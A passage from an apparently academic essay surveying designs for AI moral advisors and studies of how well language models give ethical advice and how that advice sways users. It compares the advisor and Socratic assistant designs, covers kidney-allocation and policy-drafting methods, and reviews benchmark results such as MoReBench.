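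Users who can't state their values could answer questions about particular situations, and the program would work out rules from the answers. Simple tools of this kind existed when Giubilini and Savulescu wrote. An app from the Humane Eating Project, for example, helped people find restaurants that served vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

The main objection is that an advisor may entrench bad values. Suppose a man is choosing care for his father but is mostly concerned about his inheritance. The advisor would find him the cheapest care available, probably more effectively than he could himself.

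Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters" to deal with bad values. Experts would program in limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. These limits would give the wrong answer when, say, killing is the only way to defend other people, but Giubilini and Savulescu think such cases are very rare. The filters wouldn't stop the son, because choosing cheap care is neither killing nor stealing. Stricter filters might stop him, but they would leave users less room for their own values.

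Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) reply in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that moral values conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination, for example, could clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. They also doubt that people have one stable set of values to enter. People's priorities change with experience and with how a choice is described, and Liu and colleagues think people need this flexibility to cope with new situations. The advisor could ask for the user's criteria each time, as Giubilini and Savulescu suggest, but the answers might depend on how it worded the questions.

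Giubilini and Savulescu also argue that surprising advice can lead users to rethink their values. A user who enters strict utilitarian criteria might learn that she should give away half her income. She might decide to give a third instead, or abandon strict utilitarianism. Philosophers call this process the search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles agree with her judgements about particular cases. The process works only if the advice conflicts with something the user already believes. The son would probably not be surprised by a recommendation to choose the cheapest care home.

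### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) that the advisor makes its users too passive. Once a user has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation, and she doesn't need to understand how it follows from them. If the program stopped working, she might decide no better than before. She also has little reason to question the values she entered.

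In their alternative, the user gives the first answer and makes the final decision, and in between the program questions her as Socrates questioned the people he met. It would have six functions:

1. Check her factual claims against the evidence.
2. Point out words that she uses vaguely or in more than one sense.
3. Look for errors in her logic.
4. Tell her what the main ethical theories and common opinion hold about the issue.
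5. Warn her if something like tiredness, hunger or noise may be affecting her judgement.
6. Once she has decided, advise her how to carry out the decision.

Some older teaching programs worked in a similar way. Lara and Deckers describe one about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. The program contained interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time it asked the user whether the doctors should let him die, then presented information that might change the user's mind.

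The makers of that program had to prepare its material in advance. A current language model can respond to unexpected answers, so the Socratic assistant is much easier to build now than in 2019. In an interview published after ChatGPT became famous, Nautilus reported that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara.

### One family, two assistants

An invented case shows how the outputs of the two designs differ. Ruth has dementia, lives alone and has twice left the gas on. Before she became ill, she said she never wanted to live in a care home. Her children, Anna and Paul, are considering three options: paid carers who visit Ruth at home, a move to Anna's house, or a care home.

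If Anna uses the advisor, she starts by dividing ten points among her values. She gives five to Ruth's safety, three to Ruth's wishes and two to the effect on the rest of the family. The program gathers facts about each option and scores it out of ten on each value. It multiplies each score by the points Anna gave that value and adds up the results for each option. Giubilini and Savulescu don't specify a formula, but Lara and Deckers describe an app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics that also bases its advice on a score calculated from the user's answers.

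| Option | Safety | Ruth's wishes | Rest of the family | Total with Anna's points | Total with Paul's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers at Ruth's home | 5 | 9 | 7 | 66 | 74 |
| Living with Anna | 7 | 6 | 2 | 57 | 55 |
| Care home | 9 | 2 | 8 | 67 | 53 |

Anna's advisor recommends the care home. Paul's advisor uses the same facts but recommends carers, because Paul gives five points to Ruth's wishes and three to her safety.

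A very small change would also reverse Anna's result. If she moved a tenth of a point from safety to Ruth's wishes, carers would beat the care home by 66.4 to 66.3. The advisor ought to show her this, because a ranking alone makes the care home look like a clear winner.

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people who are close to each other could share the software, so that it takes everyone's values into account. If Anna and Paul averaged their points, carers would win by 70 to 60. But someone would have to decide whether their views should count equally and whether Ruth should have points of her own.

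With the Socratic assistant, Anna starts with an answer: her mother has to go into a care home because she isn't safe. The program might then ask questions like these:

| What the program checks | Question | What Anna might do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What makes you think she would be safer in this care home? | Ask how often its residents fall |
| Clarity | What do you mean by "safe"? | Realize that she has thought about fire but not about loneliness |
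| Logic | Do the accidents with the gas show that she can't live at home, or that she can't have a gas cooker? | Consider an electric cooker |
| Consistency | You followed your father's wishes about his treatment. Why not your mother's? | Give Ruth's wishes more weight, or explain the difference |
| Ethical debate | Do her earlier wishes matter more than what she wants now? | Ask Ruth what she wants now |
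| Anna's own condition | You slept four hours last night. Do you have to decide today? | Wait until the morning |

This assistant doesn't rank the options. Anna might still choose the care home, or she might try carers and an electric cooker for a month. Either way, she would be better able to explain her reasons to Paul. An advisor could also suggest the cooker, but it would rank that option by the points Anna had already assigned, whereas the question about her father prompts her to reconsider those points.

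The advisor has advantages too. It compares all three options on every value, which Anna might never do in a conversation, and it takes much less of her time.

### When questions don't help

The Socratic assistant may leave its user no wiser. If Anna is exhausted and the care home will hold a room only until Friday, more questions may add to her worries. Designers could reduce this problem by letting her ask the assistant to rank her options once she has answered the questions.

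Other users may only get better at defending what they already wanted. The son who cares about his inheritance could hold, clearly, consistently and without factual error, that his own interests matter more than his father's. The assistant's questions could expose the false beliefs or double standards behind many bad moral views, but his view depends on neither. The assistant could tell him that most people reject his view, though he may already know that.

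The assistant could also fail if a user reaches a better judgement but is not motivated to act on it. Lara and Deckers reply that good arguments can change people's feelings, and that virtual reality could give users a more vivid sense of how their choices affect others. They also expect people to find the program more persuasive than a human partner because they will trust it more.

This expectation fits badly with their criticism of the advisor. They worry that people who believe a reliable machine supports their decisions will be less willing to rethink their values. But the same trust could lead people to abandon a good view because the Socratic assistant questioned it.

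The Socratic assistant is also less neutral than Lara and Deckers intend. They want it to be free of bias towards particular values and ethical theories, but they also want it to tell users that their judgements need an ultimate criterion to be coherent. In their example, a user justifies one act by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons, and the program asks for a further criterion to reconcile the two. Particularists, and anyone who believes in several basic duties, would deny that the user had made a mistake. Designers could drop this requirement and have the program check only for contradictions, but it would still influence users through which claims it questioned.

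### A prediction of what people would choose on reflection

A hospital once woke a transplant surgeon at 3 a.m. and gave him a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to give surgeons like him a model that predicts what they would choose if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. The same method can model a group, such as the public. It works roughly as follows:

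1. Researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and shouldn't affect who gets a kidney.
2. They merge duplicates, add features that moral theories treat as relevant, and check the new list with other participants.
3. They describe pairs of patients in which the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants may choose to flip a coin.
4. A computer learns to predict the choices from the features.
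5. The researchers correct the model for the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, nearly all participants thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. A large majority thought that race, gender and wealth should not. They disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record should count, and whether the number of children or elderly relatives the patient supports should.

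In the third step, the number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature favors one patient or the other, 3 features can conflict in 3 ways, 10 features in 511 ways and 20 features in 524,287 ways. Nobody could answer that many questions, so the researchers use the conflicts that give the most information about how people weigh the features.

To correct for ignorance, researchers can give some participants more information and measure how their choices change. If people choose differently once they know what dialysis is like, the model can estimate what the other participants would have chosen with that knowledge.

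The surgeon still makes the decision. If the model's answer matches his, he can be more confident. If it differs, he has a reason to think again or, if there is time, to consult the hospital's ethics committee. The model can therefore flag a possible mistake without being given the right answer.

The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney* describes an early algorithm that the team built from the choices of nearly 300 people online. It favors young patients who drink only occasionally and have not had cancer, so older and sicker patients have to wait. The researchers point out that panels of human experts make similar choices.

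A group model may copy a bias that the whole group shares. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave out features such as race and then check for indirect bias, because a patient's postal code can reveal a lot about race and wealth. If black and white patients who are otherwise alike had different chances of getting a kidney, they would correct the model.

This can remove biases that people recognize as biases. But most participants said that past drinking and drug use should count against a patient. If that is a prejudice against people with addictions, the survey will record it as a morally relevant feature. The model may then flag a surgeon's decision as a mistake because the surgeon doesn't share the prejudice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that even ideal observers could be wrong, and treat the model's prediction only as evidence. It is weak evidence on any question where the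 surgeon has reason to think most people are prejudiced.

A model's feedback can also change the judgements it is supposed to check. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people random assessments of their values that supposedly came from an AI. Participants who read that they would care more about life expectancy then favored patients with longer to live.

### Principles and judgements as data

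Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium for researchers and engineers. They would express moral principles as code or mathematics and survey experts and the public for their judgements about particular cases. They would then run the principles on test cases, look for conflicts with the judgements, and revise either the principles or the judgements.

For example, an algorithm might give kidneys first to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable. A test might then show that this puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, because they tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would change the algorithm and test it again. A computer can check many more cases than a philosopher can, although Awad and colleagues note that there are far too many possible cases to check them all. This process produces a better algorithm rather than advice to one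 person, and a hospital could use the algorithm as either a moral assistant or a moral decider.

When the computer finds a conflict, people have to decide which side is wrong. A German commission on self-driving cars ruled that a car must not use people's ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public would typically spare the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that better information sometimes brings the public closer to the experts, and that a policy may be unworkable if the public rejects it completely, but neither point settles whether age should matter.

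Another common objection to reflective equilibrium is that coherent views can still be wrong. A racist society could make its principles and judgements agree. Awad and colleagues also require principles and judgements to fit with scientific knowledge, which would rule out any racist principle that depends on false claims about biology, but not the conviction that one's own race simply matters more.

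*Doing Ethics with AI* (Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure that selects a single policy. Its co-authors include the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, who also helped to design the artificial moral advisor. The paper calls the field "practical ethics engineering", which involves turning a moral concept into a model that people can calculate with, then into one that a computer can run, and finally into an AI model.

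In Structurally Analyzed Collective Reflective Equilibrium (SACRE), an analyst describes a problem and collects possible policies from public preferences, expert judgements and ethical frameworks. The method first scores how well the public's policies agree with the experts', and then how well both agree with the policies from the frameworks. It selects the policy with the highest total score.

Suppose the question is when families may put a tracking device on a relative with dementia. The public would allow it whenever the family wants it, the experts would allow it if the relative agreed before becoming ill, and a theory based on autonomy would allow it only if the relative agrees now. In this invented example, agreement between each pair of policies is scored out of 100. The public's and the experts' policies score 70, the experts' and the theory's score 60, and the public's and the theory's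 score 30. Adding each policy's two scores gives 100 for the public's, 130 for the experts' and 90 for the theory's, so the experts' policy wins.

Now suppose the analyst adds a utilitarian policy, which allows tracking if it prevents injuries. This policy scores 90 with the public's policy and 50 with the experts'. The public's policy now wins by 190 to 180, although nobody has changed their mind about tracking. Engineer A had the same problem when he followed the most probable moral theory, because the advice depended on how he counted the theories.

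SACRE also favors policies that resemble the others. In a society where the public, the experts and the accepted moral theories all supported slavery, a proposal to abolish it would have lost. Because the procedure records every policy and score, critics can find the choice that produced the result, which they could not do with an unexplained verdict. That is a reason to use SACRE to start a debate, but it does not support Ghose and colleagues' claim that the winner is the most coherently justified policy.

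Ghose and colleagues have built some of the software. They offer a web application that demonstrates SACRE step by step, and a workbench called Alethic-ISM that records each step in a computation. They also describe a way to train AI models on SACRE's results. They are still developing their collection of bioethics cases for testing such methods. Their 2026 paper does not yet list a journal.

### Drafts from a language model, decisions from a committee

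Rivelli designed AIMED for people who make rules for others. It depends on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream isn't evidence that the idea is right. Similarly, a language model may suggest a good policy, but the suggestion itself is no reason to adopt it. If the model also supplies a good argument, people can use it once they have checked it and are willing to defend it themselves.

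AIMED has four stages:

1. Researchers use text-analysis programs to map what people have written about the problem, and they identify ambiguities and conflicts between values.
2. A small group of experts states a guiding principle and works with a language model to turn it into several draft rules.
3. A committee of different people debates the drafts without AI. It can choose one, amend it or ask for new drafts, and it records its reasons.
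4. After the rule comes into use, people monitor the results. They must revise or withdraw the rule if it doesn't work as they expected.

Each draft has to be a procedure that people can follow step by step. For a care home, one might read: "If a resident tries to leave at night twice in a week, call the family the next day, and do not lock the door until a doctor has seen the resident." The committee can work out in advance what this rule will do. It couldn't do that if the home asked a language model each night what to do, because the model might give different answers to the same question.

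The language model can still influence the committee through what it leaves out, as SIROCCO could. If every draft deals only with locks and alarms, the committee may never consider hiring another night nurse. Rivelli has experts direct the drafting, and the committee can ask for new drafts, but this doesn't help if nobody notices the omission. To catch omissions, some committee members could write down their own options before they read the drafts.

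AIMED may also be slower than Rivelli hopes. He wants to use AI because institutions deliberate too slowly to keep up with new technology. A language model can speed up research and drafting, but the committee still has to meet, argue and record its reasons. That effort makes sense for a care home whose rule will affect hundreds of residents, but is far too much for Anna and Paul, who have to decide by Friday.

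## How good AI ethical advice is

Anna and Paul have to decide by Friday, so they would probably just ask a general-purpose language model what to do about their mother. Researchers first judged such advice by asking readers how much they liked it. More recently they have tried to grade the reasoning behind it, and they disagree about how well the models do.

### What readers think of the advice

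In 2023 Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested GPT-4 on letters to "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They showed his answers and GPT-4's to people recruited online, Wharton MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. No group found either source's advice significantly more useful. When they had to choose, the online participants picked GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time, while the students and the panel had no significant preference.

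Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with the newer GPT-4o. They found that Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's (quoted in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu). Newer models have since replaced both, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

As with Delphi's approval ratings, "correct" here means only that readers agreed with the advice. Suppose a model had told Engineer A that a brief mention in his confidential report was enough. The Board would have called this advice wrong, but it could have been clear, kind and well argued, and he might have rated it highly because it let him keep his client without feeling guilty.

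The ratings are some evidence that GPT-4's advice was not full of crude errors, since the Wharton panel would probably have preferred Appiah's if it had been. But finding no significant difference does not show that the two sets of answers were equally good.

### The case for grading the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. Only 27 graded the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information.

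Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to focus less on verdicts and more on reasons. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so anyone who wants a single answer key has to combine their opinions. Different ways of combining them give different keys, and the result may be inconsistent. Suppose three engineers agree that Engineer A should tell the city if the danger is serious and a report would help, and should otherwise keep quiet.

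| | Is the danger serious? | Would a report help? | Should he tell the city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority isn't. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues propose judging AI ethical advisers by whether they are reasonable, the standard that people in a society with many moral views apply to one another, rather than against an answer key. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People who disagree with such an adviser can still follow the advice, check it and predict where it will go wrong.

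This seems a better standard than agreement with a survey, but it still requires someone to judge the conclusions. Somebody has to set the range of acceptable answers, and advice to hide a deadly fault is worse than advice not to hide it, even if it is better argued.

The reasons a model gives may also have had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict, and none of the 69 papers tested for this. Such a mismatch matters more when a model makes moral decisions than when it assists with them, because Engineer A can judge an argument on its merits, wherever it came from, but a firm that lets a model act alone needs to know that the same reasons will guide the model next time.

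### Marks from philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of moral reasoning. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

In one scenario, a user asks whether to keep away from an aging alcoholic father to protect their own mental health. An answer earns three points for noting that constant support could leave the user less able to help in the long run, and two for asking whether others could share the care. It loses two for dismissing the father's claim to care because of his past behavior. A perfect answer scores 100 and the worst scores 0. If these were the only three criteria, an answer that made the first point, omitted the second and did not dismiss the father's claim would get 5 of the 7 available points (three for the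 first point and two for avoiding the penalty), for a score of about 71.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to decide whether each answer met each criterion. Its agreement with human graders was 76 in its worst category, on a measure where 100 is perfect. The graders didn't always agree with each other either.

They then tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, on 500 of the scenarios. The figures below are the percentages of criteria the models satisfied, counting each avoided fault as a satisfied criterion.

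| What the criteria check | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 69.1 | 32.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 65.1 | 26.9 |
| Helping the user to act | 50.1 | 71.1 | 27.0 |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 85.5 | 72.0 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing reasons. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and soon play worse in tournaments. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often discussed the considerations in abstract terms and recommended a compromise without saying what to do.

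These figures come from the models' thinking traces, the text a model produces before its answer, but a person seeking advice mostly reads the answer. For models such as Gemini, researchers can usually see only a summary of the trace, so a low score may reflect a short summary more than poor thinking. Chiu and colleagues also found that small models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, and they suspect this is because the small models wrote out steps that the larger ones left implicit.

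A related set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason within a particular moral theory when told to. The models averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but only 58.0 for virtue ethics. An advisor that is supposed to apply its user's own values might therefore give worse help to someone who cares most about character than to a utilitarian.

A score of 50 or 60 is close to what experts' own essays received. Chiu and colleagues also had experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios, and aimed for high quality. One group's essays averaged 53, and another group's, which argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 55. So even experts who are trying to reason well satisfy only part of a list that other experts wrote.

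### A more optimistic reading

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. (Lazar also worked on *Beyond Verdicts*, so he does not always defend the models.) They point out that the philosophers' task was to list everything a good answer might include, while the models' task was to write an answer, which nobody expects to include everything.

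They therefore also asked models to write criteria for 100 of the scenarios and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Ordinary answer | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

These results are good evidence that models can list most of the considerations a philosopher would think of, but poor evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, yet it comes within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6 on this task, so the task can't require much skill. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organizing them into a sound answer are different abilities.

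Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. But 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides of the dilemma fairly, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of these may not be moral considerations. The philosophers more often added effects specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career or to an institution. Engineer A already knows that his dilemma has two sides, but he might need a program to point out a specific effect, such as that the tenants could sue.

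Zhu and Lazar's other complaint is that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Some combined several requirements, and others fitted only one line of argument, although the philosophers had been asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria and proposed more general versions of those that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

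The experts' essays support the complaint, because if good essays score in the fifties, the criteria are probably stricter than the word "essential" suggests. But the higher figure is hard to interpret, because removing requirements makes any test easier. MoReBench's instructions also asked for criteria specific to each dilemma, and a general criterion may leave out the detail that made the original worth including. Under the new criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9, so the revised test hardly distinguishes between them.

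Language models also did both the rewriting and the scoring. Zhu and Lazar didn't score any human answers under the new criteria, which would have helped show whether a score of 89 is impressive. They also say their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. But their paper does establish that a score of 70 on the original test wasn't good evidence of poor reasoning.

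### Finding what matters in an untidy case

MoReBench's scenarios come with most of the relevant facts already picked out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant facts themselves.

Two experiments tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model read 12 cases and answered five questions about each: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what the overall verdict is, and what further information would help. People without philosophical training answered the same questions. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

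The first experiment used published cases. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any question, and most did better on some. The second used new cases, which Kilov and colleagues designed to hide the relevant features among irrelevant details and to avoid morally loaded words. The table converts their estimates into the chance that a rater would prefer the model's choice of relevant features to the lay person's.

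| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. It is a reason to be cautious about tidy test cases, but the differences are modest, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about two comparisons in five. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used only each model's first answer.

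Hidden features may not fully explain the drop. The models might have seen the published cases, or discussions of them, during training. The raters also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. A cleaner test would give the same raters two versions of the same case, one tidy and one untidy.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the raters did not prefer their answers to those of lay people on any question. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases like these, or it may help and members of the public can't tell. If they can't, their ratings are also an imprecise way to judge the models.

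Four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying missing information in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had an advantage in the second. But the questionnaire included an instruction to look for missing information, which people with a problem don't usually give. The experiments didn't test whether a model would ask for missing information unprompted, as a good adviser would if Paul asked whether his mother should have carers at home but never mentioned what she wants now.

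Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is a serious fault by the standard in *Beyond Verdicts*, because a reasonable adviser treats similar cases alike.

### Resemblance to an expert's opinion

Another approach is to compare a model's answer with what an expert wrote about the same case. For *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (2025), Du, Liu and colleagues collected 196 cases with expert opinions, many about research ethics, and used 51 of the cases in their experiment. In one case, a graduate student finally gets an experiment to work late one night, and a senior colleague repeats it the next morning and takes the credit.

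Four models answered under five headings, such as key factors and proposed solutions. Du and colleagues scored the answers by how closely the text resembled the expert's. About 54% of the score was similarity of meaning, as estimated by another program, and the rest was overlap in words, phrases and spelling. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.45 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 0.41. All four scored lowest on proposed solutions, between 0.25 and 0.30.

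The scores measure how closely a model's answer resembles the expert's, though Du and colleagues describe them as accuracy. "Tell the city about the wiring" and "never tell the city about the wiring" share six words and give opposite advice. A model could also lose marks for reaching the expert's conclusion by a better argument. In the case of the stolen credit, the expert suggests asking a group of experienced scientists to settle the dispute, but telling the student to show her dated lab notes to the head of the lab would also be sensible advice.

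The four non-experts who answered the same cases scored below the models on shared wording but came closer on meaning. This may mean only that the models write more like experts, so the study doesn't measure how good their advice was. Still, the low scores for solutions fit MoReBench's finding that some models are better at analyzing a problem than at helping the user act.

### When two sacred values conflict

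Hubbard and colleagues tested whether models recognize a hard choice, using a method from moral psychology based on "sacred" values, which people think it wrong to trade for money or convenience. In a taboo trade-off, a sacred value conflicts with an ordinary one, so the choice is easy. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary values. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, as when the head of a company can afford to make its factories safer for workers or to reduce their pollution, but not both.

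GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each completed 15 runs in April 2025. In every run, the model rated the difficulty of one trade-off of each kind and marked its choice on a sliding scale between the two options.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Runs favoring the first option | Runs at the midpoint | Runs favoring the second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
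| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The models rated tragic trade-offs as about twice as difficult as taboo ones, but they chose the same option in 87% of the runs. People in earlier studies split roughly evenly between the two options. Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' behavior to crocodile tears. They worry that people will place undeserved trust in a model that appears to agonize over a choice but nearly always favors the same values.

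"More certain than people" may overstate the result. Fifteen runs of one model are more like asking one person 15 times than surveying 15 people, and a person with a settled view would also repeat it. The models' average position on the scale was 2.65 for tragic trade-offs, compared with 1.48 for taboo ones and 3.45 for routine ones, so they leaned towards worker safety much less firmly than they rejected profit at the workers' expense. The models also favored the first option in routine trade-offs, by 26 runs to 3, so a tendency to choose the first option might explain part of the pattern. Swapping the order of the options would test this.

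A consistent preference isn't necessarily a mistake either. Protecting people from immediate danger before reducing pollution is a defensible policy. The advice would be flawed if it didn't show how close the choice was. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that models could alert users to the moral ambiguity and decline to recommend an action. Someone like Anna, who has to decide by Friday, would probably find a recommendation more useful if it came with a clear statement of the best case against it.

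### Good advice and hard problems

The situations in these tests are all far simpler than those in which moral problems become computationally hard. MoReBench's scenarios average 195 words and usually offer two possible actions, so even a score of 100 on every scenario would not be evidence against the theorems.

The theorems don't explain the models' mistakes either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked the effect of chess tutors, it hadn't run out of time searching through 2⁵⁰ plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than lay people at picking out the relevant facts in a short story, which lay people can evidently do without an exponential search. If too little computation were the main obstacle, large models should also have clearly outperformed small ones in MoReBench, but they often didn't.

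Researchers could test the effect of hardness directly by giving models the relief coordinator's problem with 10, 20 and then 40 volunteers, and measuring how far each proposed team falls short of the best one. The results would probably depend on whether the models could run code, because ordinary programs can solve the problem for 40 volunteers in moments. The test would measure how well models choose teams, which is only a small part of giving moral advice.

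The evidence does weaken another version of the impossibility claim, McLaren's 2006 doubt that anyone could state ethical problems precisely enough for a machine to work on them. Language models can now answer an ordinary letter with most of the considerations a philosopher would list, without anyone first formally specifying the problem or defining "harm". But the lack of a specification is also why the graders can't agree on whether the same answers deserve 71 or 89.

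The evidence best supports using these models to suggest considerations in a case that the user has already described well. There is less evidence that they can weigh those considerations, or notice a fact that the user mentions only in passing. The least favorable results on noticing facts come from models of 2024 and early 2025, while Zhu and Lazar's more favorable results include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may be better at it. These two studies can't settle the question, because Zhu and Lazar used the tidy cases. Until someone tests current models on the untidy ones, a user would be wise to state the important facts at the start, such as the wiring in Engineer A's case.

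## How AI advice changes the people who use it

The case for AI assistants assumes that a person who gets advice still deliberates. If Anna reads a model's recommendation, thinks it over and chooses the care home, the model has assisted her. But if she would have done whatever it recommended, the model has in effect made the decision, even though she signed the forms.

Advice would be pointless if it never changed anyone's mind, so a change of mind isn't a bad sign in itself. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) distinguish two ways it can happen in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. A person may weigh the adviser's reasons and see for herself that she was wrong, or she may change her mind because the adviser said so, which philosophers call deference. Most people sensibly defer to physicists about physics, but moral deference seems worse to many philosophers, partly because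 it limits moral growth. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so has no reasons of her own to apply to the next case.

### Contradictory advice

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it repeatedly whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. For their paper *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they kept three answers on each side and tested how these affected readers.

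Each participant read one answer and then judged one of two trolley cases, which involved either pulling a switch or pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some participants knew that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others read the same words attributed to an unspecified "moral advisor".

The advice shifted people's judgements in both cases, and in the bridge case it changed which view the majority held. Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% thought it right to push the stranger after advice in favor, compared with 25% after advice against. With the "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. The two answers can't both be right, so people who followed whichever advice ChatGPT gave were relying on something close to chance.

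Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and they could be right. A gap of 38 points means that at least 38% of people would answer differently depending on which advice they read. But each person read only one piece of advice, and about half of that 38% would have read advice for the side they already favored. The gap therefore requires only about 19% of answers to have changed, and 20% of participants acknowledged that theirs might have.

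There is better evidence that people underestimated the influence. Krügel's team assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. If participants could discount the advice, the judgements they said they would have made without it should also have been similar. But they differed between the groups in much the same way as the actual judgements. Participants were also more confident in themselves than in other people, as only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

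The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, but people who ignored the advice were probably the most likely to fail the check, so a typical reader may be harder to influence. The experiment also did not include a group that received no advice.

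People follow some kinds of moral advice more than others. In the first of four studies in Wolff's dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), participants judged nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Advice to respect a moral rule made them more likely to respect it, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In the second study, on 20 everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed what people chose.

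### Reasons seem to add little

If people deliberate about advice, a recommendation with an argument should persuade more of them than one without. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by deleting the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers to the bridge case. The table gives the percentage of their 1,269 participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

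| Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| From ChatGPT, without one | 77 | 23 | 54 |
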